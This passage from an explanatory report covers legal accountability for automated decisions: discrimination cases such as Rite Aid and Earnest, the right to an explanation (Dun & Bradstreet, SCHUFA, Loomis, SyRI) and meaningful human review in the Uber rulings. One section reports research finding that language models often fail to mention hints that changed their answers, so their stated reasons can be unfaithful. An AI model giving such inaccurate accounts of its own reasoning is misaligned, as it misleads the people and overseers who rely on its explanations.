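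A private company has no equivalent duty unless it exercises public functions. The rejected applicant could not rely on *Bridges* against the logistics company, but she could have if she had applied to a police force.

### Rite Aid

American regulators have used consumer protection law against similar failures by private companies. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case led to a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition in December 2023. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain of using the technology unfairly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers with a database of tens of thousands of images of suspected shoplifters, many of them of poor quality. According to the complaint, employees who received false alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police.

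The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask either of its two vendors whether they had. Once the system was in use, Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches. There were thousands of these, and some should have been obvious. The FTC's guidance for businesses describes a system that matched people from coast to coast with one image more than 900 times in less than a week.

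The evidence on race was less direct. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. The law firm Perkins Coie adds that the software gave lower confidence scores in those stores and for database entries with typically feminine names. These comparisons use a store's location or a person's name in place of the customer's race or sex. They are reasonable grounds to suspect discrimination, but worse cameras or more enrolled images could also cause a difference between stores.

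The complaint also gave figures, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, on where Rite Aid had installed the system. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have it. This disparity came from Rite Aid's decisions about where to install the system and would exist even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

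Rite Aid settled, accepting the ban and agreeing to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Murphy, in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, reported for the Associated Press that the company disagreed with the allegations. No court decided whether they were true. The FTC alleged that the system produced more false matches in some areas, but nearly all the failures it listed were failures of care. It said Rite Aid did not test or monitor the system, train staff or keep bad images out. The FTC could have brought most of this case without mentioning race, since a false accusation of shoplifting harms anyone.

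DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, said in a 2024 case that he did not think the FTC Act covered discrimination claims. His view may be important for future cases.

### Earnest Operations

Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans, used models to recommend whether to approve applicants and at what interest rate. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million under an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement with the state's Attorney General that took the place of a lawsuit. Three of the allegations in the agreement concern discrimination.

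Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to receive a lower score, which affected approvals and loan terms. As in the Finnish case, the lender was judging applicants partly by how other people had behaved. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before considering their ability to repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

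The third allegation was that Earnest had failed to take reasonable measures against discrimination. It had not tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required that its compliance officer receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the officer never received any.

The first two allegations describe properties of Earnest's system, and the third describes a failure of care. People had chosen the variables and weights in the refinancing model by hand, and the immigration rule was a simple cut-off. An investigator with the documents could read both, which is not true of a penalty learned by a neural network.

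The agreement doesn't include approval rates by race, so nobody outside the investigation can use it to calculate an impact ratio or apply the significance test. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, and no judge examined the evidence. In this report's terms, the settlement is not a finding about either the model or the company's care.

Earnest can no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in its models, and it must drop the automatic rejection. It must test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also record each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. These records should provide much better evidence if someone alleges discrimination in future, though the attorney general has agreed to keep confidential what Earnest disclosed in the investigation.

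### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

Massachusetts acted a few months after the federal government began to abandon the doctrine. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. HR Dive reported that the order gave the attorney general and the head of the EEOC 45 days to review pending cases that relied on the theory. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* points out that the department did so without first publishing a proposal or asking for comments. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expected other agencies to follow, since the Justice Department reviews their rules on the same subject.

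The largest step for hiring came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, told the EEOC that its interpretation of Title VII's disparate impact provisions, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. In the Office's view, a disparity should lead to liability only when it supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

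The main argument against the disparate-impact doctrine is that it pushes employers to discriminate. An employer that fears liability for unequal results can avoid it by considering race or sex when selecting people, which Title VII and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection are supposed to prevent. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* makes this its central argument. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same concern in 2009, when the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. He predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes.

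The forklift round shows how the pressure could work. The company can reach an impact ratio of 0.80 by inviting three more women. Inviting them takes almost no effort, while a validation study could take months. A manager who picks the three because they are women commits the kind of discrimination the critics describe.

Supporters of the disparate impact doctrine can reply that Title VII doesn't require equal results. An employer can keep a test with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70, or even 0.40, if the test is job-related and necessary and nobody can show a better alternative. The statute also prohibits adjusting scores by group to equalize results. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down requirements that kept people out of jobs for no good reason, whatever the company intended. Intent would often have been impossible to prove.

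The strength of the critics' argument depends largely on what employers do when they find a disparity. The doctrine works as its supporters intend if employers mostly remove bad criteria. If they mostly adjust the numbers, the critics have a point, though it is a stronger objection to a simple numerical threshold like the four-fifths guideline than to the three-step test as a whole.

The dispute matters especially for software because a model that learned to penalise employment gaps has no motive, and the vendor may not know about the penalty. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the rejected applicant would probably lose unless she could show that someone knew about the effect and wanted it. A company that had never tested its software would be legally safer than one that had tested it, found the penalty and kept it. South Wales Police, by contrast, was in breach because it had never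 tested its software.

The opinion does not change the law that courts apply. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that it is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and that it binds only the EEOC. Several groups can still use the doctrine:

- **Private individuals.** They can sue under Title VII, as Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, confirms. The age discrimination claims against Workday are private claims too, under a separate federal law.
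- **States and cities.** They can enforce their own laws. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability* mentions New York City's Human Rights Law and an Illinois law on biased AI that took effect in January 2026.

Applicants who sue on their own have to pay for experts and gather data that the EEOC could have demanded during an investigation. They may also face a new defence. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to challenge disparate impact liability in court with the Justice Department's arguments, which the Supreme Court could eventually accept.

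The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths guideline, from January 2027. The other agencies that use the Guidelines could continue to do so. Title VII's disparate impact provisions would remain, but employers would lose the official method for validating a test. The firm thinks courts may well keep using the same principles, because they reflect decades of research and Supreme Court decisions.

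Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers now find it harder to decide whether to test for bias at all. The logistics company's ratio of 0.70 can still help a rejected woman's case, but if the company responds by favouring women, a rejected man may sue for intentional discrimination. If the vendor gives the company enough access to identify the criterion that causes the gap, the company can avoid both problems by removing that criterion for everyone.

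## Transparency: how an inadequate explanation is found

Removing the criterion would help future applicants, but the woman whose résumé scored 41 would still not know why nobody replied. She could complain that the process was not transparent, but "transparency" covers at least four different duties.

| Duty | What the company has to do | What this might be for the résumé scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Say that it uses an automated system | A line in the job advertisement about software that ranks applications |
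| General explanation | Describe how the system works for everyone | A web page on what the software looks at and how recruiters use the scores |
| Individual explanation | Explain one person's result | A letter about why she scored 41 |
| Inspection | Let an outsider examine the system | Access to the model for a regulator or a court's expert |

A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. If the vendor published the model's weights, experts could inspect it, but the applicant would get millions of numbers and no reason for her score. If the logistics company sent her a clear letter about her employment gap, she would have a reason but could not check whether it was true. The Italian findings on ChatGPT partly concerned what OpenAI had told people in general about its use of their data, while Uber's drivers wanted to know about decisions that affected them individually.

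Under the GDPR, a company that makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can also request this information afterwards. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the phrase meant a description of the system or an explanation of the particular result.

### Dun & Bradstreet: a phone contract for €10 a month

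The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the decision. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

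In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought she had already received what she was owed. CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, although the agency had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

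This court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the information.

The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice, which reasoned roughly as follows in February 2025:

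1. People have the right to contest a solely automated decision and to give their point of view on it.
2. They cannot do this effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.
3. They are therefore entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company *actually applied* to their data to reach the result.
4. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
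5. The complexity of the system does not release the company from the duty to explain it.

The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. CK might then be told that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The fourth step is about complex formulas, so a simple scorecard that adds up points for five factors could still be a good explanation.

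The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK can get her own data under another part of the same right, and the agency must explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one it used. But the Court did not give her a general right to other people's scores, so she may understand the explanation without being able to verify it.

The Court held that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. It said little about how to weigh the interests, except that the result must be proportionate and should not be a refusal to provide any information. With the résumé scorer,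 an authority could examine the whole model and let the applicant learn only how much her employment gap counted. That would help her contest the decision without letting a competitor copy the model.

### When there is a right to an explanation

People have a right to an individual explanation only if a decision was solely automated, and companies often deny that it was. Two German regional courts (*Landgerichte*, or LG) reached opposite conclusions about credit scores in the same month. LG München II's *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) found that without such a decision the company had no duty to explain, and that it could also keep its algorithm secret. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) required the company to explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as an obstacle. It also held that people may be able to claim compensation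 for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, took a narrow view in a case about a mail-order company that had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The lower court thought it was enough that such companies *could* automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments after a poor score. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about this man, or how it had affected him.

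This is an obstacle for people who don't know what happened to them. The rejected applicant would have to show that the company turned her down and that her score largely determined the decision. The software's log could show that nobody opened her résumé, but the company has the log.

Article 86 of the AI Act will give some of these people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) explains that this right can cover decisions outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Clyde & Co expected the right to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those have been postponed to December 2027, so it will probably not help job applicants before then.

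### The Hamburg fine

HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report by Hamburg's data protection authority, announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, without human involvement. When they asked why, the company did not give them adequate information. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its process.

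An inadequate explanation is much easier to prove than discrimination. The authority could compare the customers' requests and the company's replies with the legal duty, without having to show that the refusals were wrong or collect statistics about other applicants. The customers' good credit made the refusals suspicious, but the company would have owed customers with bad credit an explanation too.

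The authority did not publish the company's name or its replies, so other companies can't learn from the announcement exactly what was missing. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said the general standard is that anyone who lets software make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for those decisions in an understandable way.

Regulators had punished such replies before the Court of Justice's judgment. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. It described its scoring in general terms but would not tell the customer why it considered his credit poor.

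Regulators can also be more lenient than courts. After her loan application failed, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had calculated her score of 85.96%. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that the data protection authority in Hesse thought SCHUFA had answered sufficiently and refused to intervene. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court found that SCHUFA had not explained the specific factors and their weights, and it required the authority to enforce the woman's right to an explanation.

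### Two letters to the rejected applicant

Suppose the right applies and the applicant asks the logistics company why it turned her down. This reply would probably fail:

> We use advanced software to assess all applications fairly and consistently. It considers more than 100 features of each résumé, including experience, qualifications and career history, and weights them by their importance for the job. Your résumé received 41 points out of 100. Other applicants were a better match.

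The letter tells her that the company uses software and roughly how the software works. But the company could send the same letter to all 1,800 people whose résumés nobody read, changing only the score. The letter doesn't tell her which of her data mattered or what would have led to a different result, and attaching the model's source code would not fix this.

A better reply might pass:

> No recruiter read your résumé. Our software gave it 41 points out of 100, and our recruiters read only the 200 résumés with the highest scores, all of which had at least 58. The software used your employment dates, job titles, qualifications and licences. Your employment gap from 2022 to 2026 lowered your score more than anything else. Without the gap, your résumé would have scored 61 and a recruiter would have read it. If you reply, a recruiter will read your résumé and anything you tell us about the gap.

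She can contest this decision because she knows what to argue about. A court that follows Bayreuth might also want to know how much her qualifications and job titles counted. To write the letter, the company would need the vendor to rerun her résumé through the version of the model that scored it in 2026. As the controller, the company could not simply tell her to ask the vendor.

The better letter meets the duty to explain, but it does not make the decision lawful. It may give her the first fact she needs for a discrimination claim, because it confirms that the gap lowered her score by 20 points. Some companies may therefore prefer to be vague and risk a fine.

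### Can a large model give its real reasons?

Suppose the vendor replaces the scorer with a large language model that reads each résumé, scores it and writes a paragraph explaining the score. The explanation may be fluent but have little to do with how the model arrived at the score. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output.

Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether models disclose what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better, but a company still can't assume that a model's stated reasons are faithful.

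One objection to the legal duty itself is that if nobody can say why a large model produced a particular score, companies must either stop using such models for these decisions or send people invented reasons.

The usual reply is that the duty concerns the procedure and the data, not the model's internal computations. The company knows which data it gave the model, what instructions it wrote and where it set the cut-off. It can also test how different data would have changed the result, even if it can't see how the model works internally. For example, it could run the applicant's résumé 20 times with the gap and 20 times without it, and get average scores of 42 and 60. If individual scores typically vary by about 5 points from run to run, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.6 points, so a difference of 18 points is far too large to be due to chance.

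The reply counters the claim that an explanation is impossible. It also means that a company cannot just forward the model's own explanation, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of what the company *actually applied*, and a convincing but false reason does not meet that requirement.

German regulators made a similar distinction in guidance from October 2025 on systems that search a set of documents and pass relevant passages to a language model. According to the summary in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the Hamburg authority's annual report, users can see which documents an answer draws on, but the language model's internal processes remain hard to follow. The list of documents is useful, but it mainly shows what the model received, and the model may not have used all of them.

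Reruns can show that the gap lowered her score, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of outdated skills or of motherhood. The company can also choose which results to report. If a forklift licence would have raised her score to 59, the company could truthfully tell her that with a licence she would have reached a recruiter, and leave out the gap. Unless someone examined the system, neither she nor a regulator who saw only the letter could tell that the explanation was selective.

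### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court had to decide what follows when nobody outside the vendor can do that. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely people with a similar history are to reoffend. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and he imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

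Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights and the calculation as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen his scores and the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so he could check the answers. He had also seen everything the judge had seen.

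This is a weak answer to his complaint. If Northpointe had counted one answer twice, the score would be wrong even though all 21 answers were correct. It also doesn't help much that the judge knew as little as the defendant. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, because that was secret too.

The court instead relied on limiting what judges may do with the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score has to carry a written warning that:

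- the developer keeps the weights secret
- the score can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk too often
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- it was not designed for sentencing.

Loomis lost because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica article republished by Urban Milwaukee, expresses doubt that judges could follow the warnings in practice. A judge who has read "high risk" can't easily give that label only the permitted weight.

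The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, but American law does not always accept secret scores. Chatham House describes a federal case from May 2017 in Houston, where the school district wanted to dismiss teachers who received low scores from a private company's algorithm. The judge let the teachers' due process claim continue because they could not verify or replicate their scores. The district settled and abandoned the system. In 2019, Idaho passed a law that covers pretrial risk assessment tools but not sentencing. It opens the data and records behind these tools to public inspection and stops developers from using trade secrecy to block discovery in criminal cases.

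### SyRI: a system that the court could not check

The Dutch government used *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) to look for fraud in benefits and taxes. SyRI combined data from several public bodies, and the data could cover 17 broad categories. A risk model gave people points for certain indicators, with more points for less probable ones, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. Staff checked potential hits further, and the labour inspectorate could then file a risk report, which stayed in a register for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned.

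Civil rights groups sued. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but it would not disclose the model or the indicators, because people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check this description. It accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life, but held that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough and therefore violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

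The judges ruled this way partly because of the secrecy, but also because the law allowed the use of almost any kind of personal data and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. They left open whether other legal safeguards could have made up for the lack of insight into the model.

The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would make connections based on bias, for instance against people with an immigration background. The judges could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk, because nobody had shown them how the model worked. They did not find that SyRI was discriminatory, although Chatham House writes that they did.

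*Loomis* and *SyRI* differ largely because of who had to justify what. The missing information counted against the Dutch government, which had to show that its intrusion into private life was necessary, and against Loomis, who was challenging his sentence. The Hague court also reviewed legislation that affected many people, while the Wisconsin court reviewed one sentence that other reasons also supported.

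The Dutch government did not appeal, and SyRI stayed out of use. In 2024 parliament passed a law, which critics called "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public and private bodies that investigate fraud and organised crime. How much must be disclosed about such systems is still disputed. The University of Antwerp notes that disclosing some indicators is necessary to guard against discrimination, while disclosing all of them could help organised criminals. This risk is a good reason not to publish a fraud model in full, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a judge who can examine it in confidence, as the Court of Justice later required for credit scores.

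## Human oversight: how token human review is found

Staff checked SyRI's potential hits before anyone could file a risk report. Companies often describe a similar check when somebody complains that software decided their case. The reviewer may have examined the case carefully or only clicked "approve", and both can leave the same entry in a log.

### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts *solely automated decisions* with legal or similarly serious effects. According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, the article applies only if there is a decision about an individual. The GDPR's recitals give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

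A company can still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 does not apply to a decision if someone properly considers the case beforehand. If someone looks at the case afterwards because the person affected complained, that review is only a safeguard, and the company still needs one of the three exceptions.

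The joint guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities require *meaningful* human involvement for a decision to fall outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. If "solely" were read literally, a company could avoid the rule by having someone press a button to approve each decision. According to a passage that Zwenne (2022) quotes, a decision based on a software recommendation is not solely automated if a human reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account.

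On this reading, the logistics company has a problem with the 1,800 résumés that nobody opened. Its recruiters chose to stop after 200 names, but they were deciding only how much to read and did not consider the rejected applicant's data. The company has a better argument under the contract exception. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. With only 2,000 applications, though, the company would find it hard to defend using software as "necessary".

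### How the AI Act's duty differs

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also let them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

A vendor can meet this duty while its customer breaches Article 22. For example, the software might show the full résumé next to every score, with a button for overruling the score, but the recruiters might never scroll past the 200th of 2,000 names, so nobody reviews the rest. Conversely, if the software showed only the scores, the vendor would probably fail Article 14, but a customer that printed and read all 2,000 résumés would not be making solely automated decisions.

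An investigator can assess compliance with much of Article 14 of the AI Act from the product and its instructions, but assessing compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR requires knowing what people did in particular cases. The cases decided so far fall under the GDPR because the AI Act's human oversight duty does not apply yet.

### Four Uber drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, but that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's signal.

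In 2021, a lower court accepted Uber's review process as meaningful human intervention. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the judges relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree.

The appeal judges wanted evidence that human review had taken place. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court also saw no sign that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side, and it held that the decisions about those three were solely automated.

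The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

Uber described the same software, team and protocols for all four decisions, so the court must have judged each decision separately rather than the system as a whole. The interview is an imperfect test, because a reviewer can study a file closely without phoning anyone, or hold an interview and then simply follow the software's recommendation. But someone can prove that an interview took place, and Uber offered no comparable fact for the other three decisions.

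The other two judgments concerned requests for information about further automated processes. Lomas (2023), in *The Netherlands*, reports that the court counted fraud scores, ratings and pricing among the automated decisions. The phrase about a symbolic act comes from the deactivation case, not the one against Ola.

The court also held that drivers have a right to information about the logic behind a decision only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, because it leaves out people whose case a human formally decided after an algorithm had done most of the assessment. A company that can prove meaningful review therefore avoids two duties. Uber was also slow to comply on the points it had lost. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a further ruling against it in October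 2023, with penalty payments of €584,000.

### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty so far for solely automated decisions also concerns Uber. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took them to France's data protection authority, the CNIL. The AP handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

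The AP made findings about conduct between 2018 and 2022:

- Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud.
- It also deactivated accounts over low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low.
- Uber did not tell drivers enough about these automated decisions.

Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked, so even a temporary block had a significant effect. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two examples of what the software treated as fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

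CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the reasoning as the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making process. The CNIL helped the AP with the checks and the analysis of the evidence, but neither authority's announcement describes the logs, policies or testimony behind the finding. PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), a press release from the Swiss association that helped drivers obtain their data, reports that the association's research showed Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or any chance to appeal.

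Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a human reviewed the case before any suspension became permanent (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The dispute over permanent deactivations is therefore mostly about whether a person took part. If Uber's records show that someone did, the AP will have to argue that the involvement was only token, as the Amsterdam court found for the three drivers. Law firms already draw a lesson about token review from the fine. *Uber's €825 million fine* (Cripps, 2026) warns that adding a nominal review stage may not be enough. The warning is sound, but the guidelines and the Amsterdam judgment support it better than the fine does, because the fine concerns a lack of any review.

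Uber's current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The dispute process would not have changed the finding, because an appeal comes after the driver has stopped earning. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions *first*.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but the count leaves out other years and drivers suspended over suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total. The AP started its calculation of the fine from Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the legal maximum.

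Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by October 2026. The AP said that Uber had already stopped the violations, so the appeal is about past conduct and money. As Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* points out, the announcement leaves out whether Uber relied on one of the three exceptions, which the appeal may also raise.

A separate Dutch lawsuit makes a much broader claim. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a 2026 summons, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 every time its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. No human could review each of these decisions quickly enough for waiting passengers, so the court will probably have to decide whether a decision about one ride is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, or whether an exception covers it.

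The EU has adopted a stricter rule for account closures. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. Platforms cannot avoid this requirement by having workers sign a consent form. But they can have someone approve whatever the software proposes, so courts will still have to determine whether a human really made the decision.

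### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A bank employee who sincerely decides on a loan may still have little influence on the outcome if the bank refuses nearly everyone with a low credit score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case was part of a woman's dispute over her score of 85.96% from the credit agency SCHUFA. A Wiesbaden court ruled in her favour in 2025.

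SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Wiesbaden court saw that, on this argument, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice agreed that this would leave a gap in people's protection. It held that producing the score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The fact that mattered most, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

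The judgment moves part of the responsibility to whoever produces the score. It would not normally apply to the vendor of the résumé scorer, because the vendor processes the applicants' data on the logistics company's behalf. A job site that scored candidates for its own purposes and sold the scores to employers would be much closer to SCHUFA's position.

The Court did not quantify "strongly". It also did not prohibit software from selecting people for human review. In an opinion on Dutch public bodies, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated risk selection without a specific law if the body has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and a human then meaningfully assesses the selected cases. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added in a letter that the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. A benefits office could therefore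 let software pick 500 files for inspection. If the software also froze payments on those files, it would affect people before an inspector had assessed their cases.

### The facts that count

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) mentions online job applications as one use. The guidance has not removed all the uncertainty. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of comments on the draft, reports that respondents asked what a "decision" is and what legal status the document would have.

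The table sets out the facts that an investigator would want to know about the logistics company. They have unequal support in law.

| Fact | What it might be for the résumé scorer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The recruiter can invite someone with a low score | EU guidelines |
| Competence | She knows the job and the software's weak points | EU guidelines |
| Information | She sees the résumé as well as the score | EU guidelines |
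| Contact | She asks the applicant about the gap | Amsterdam judgment, as evidence of real involvement |
| Timing | She reads the résumé before the rejection goes out | The AP's statement on Uber and its 2024 opinion |
| Time per case | She spends three minutes on each résumé | No minimum in the EU guidelines or the judgments above |
| Override rate | She departs from the software's advice in 5% of cases | Some in SCHUFA ("almost all cases"), but no threshold |

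Review time is most useful as evidence when it is extreme. If the log shows that a recruiter rejected 160 applicants in eight minutes, she averaged three seconds on each and cannot have read their résumés. An average of three minutes per applicant would be much weaker evidence of token review.

### A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time

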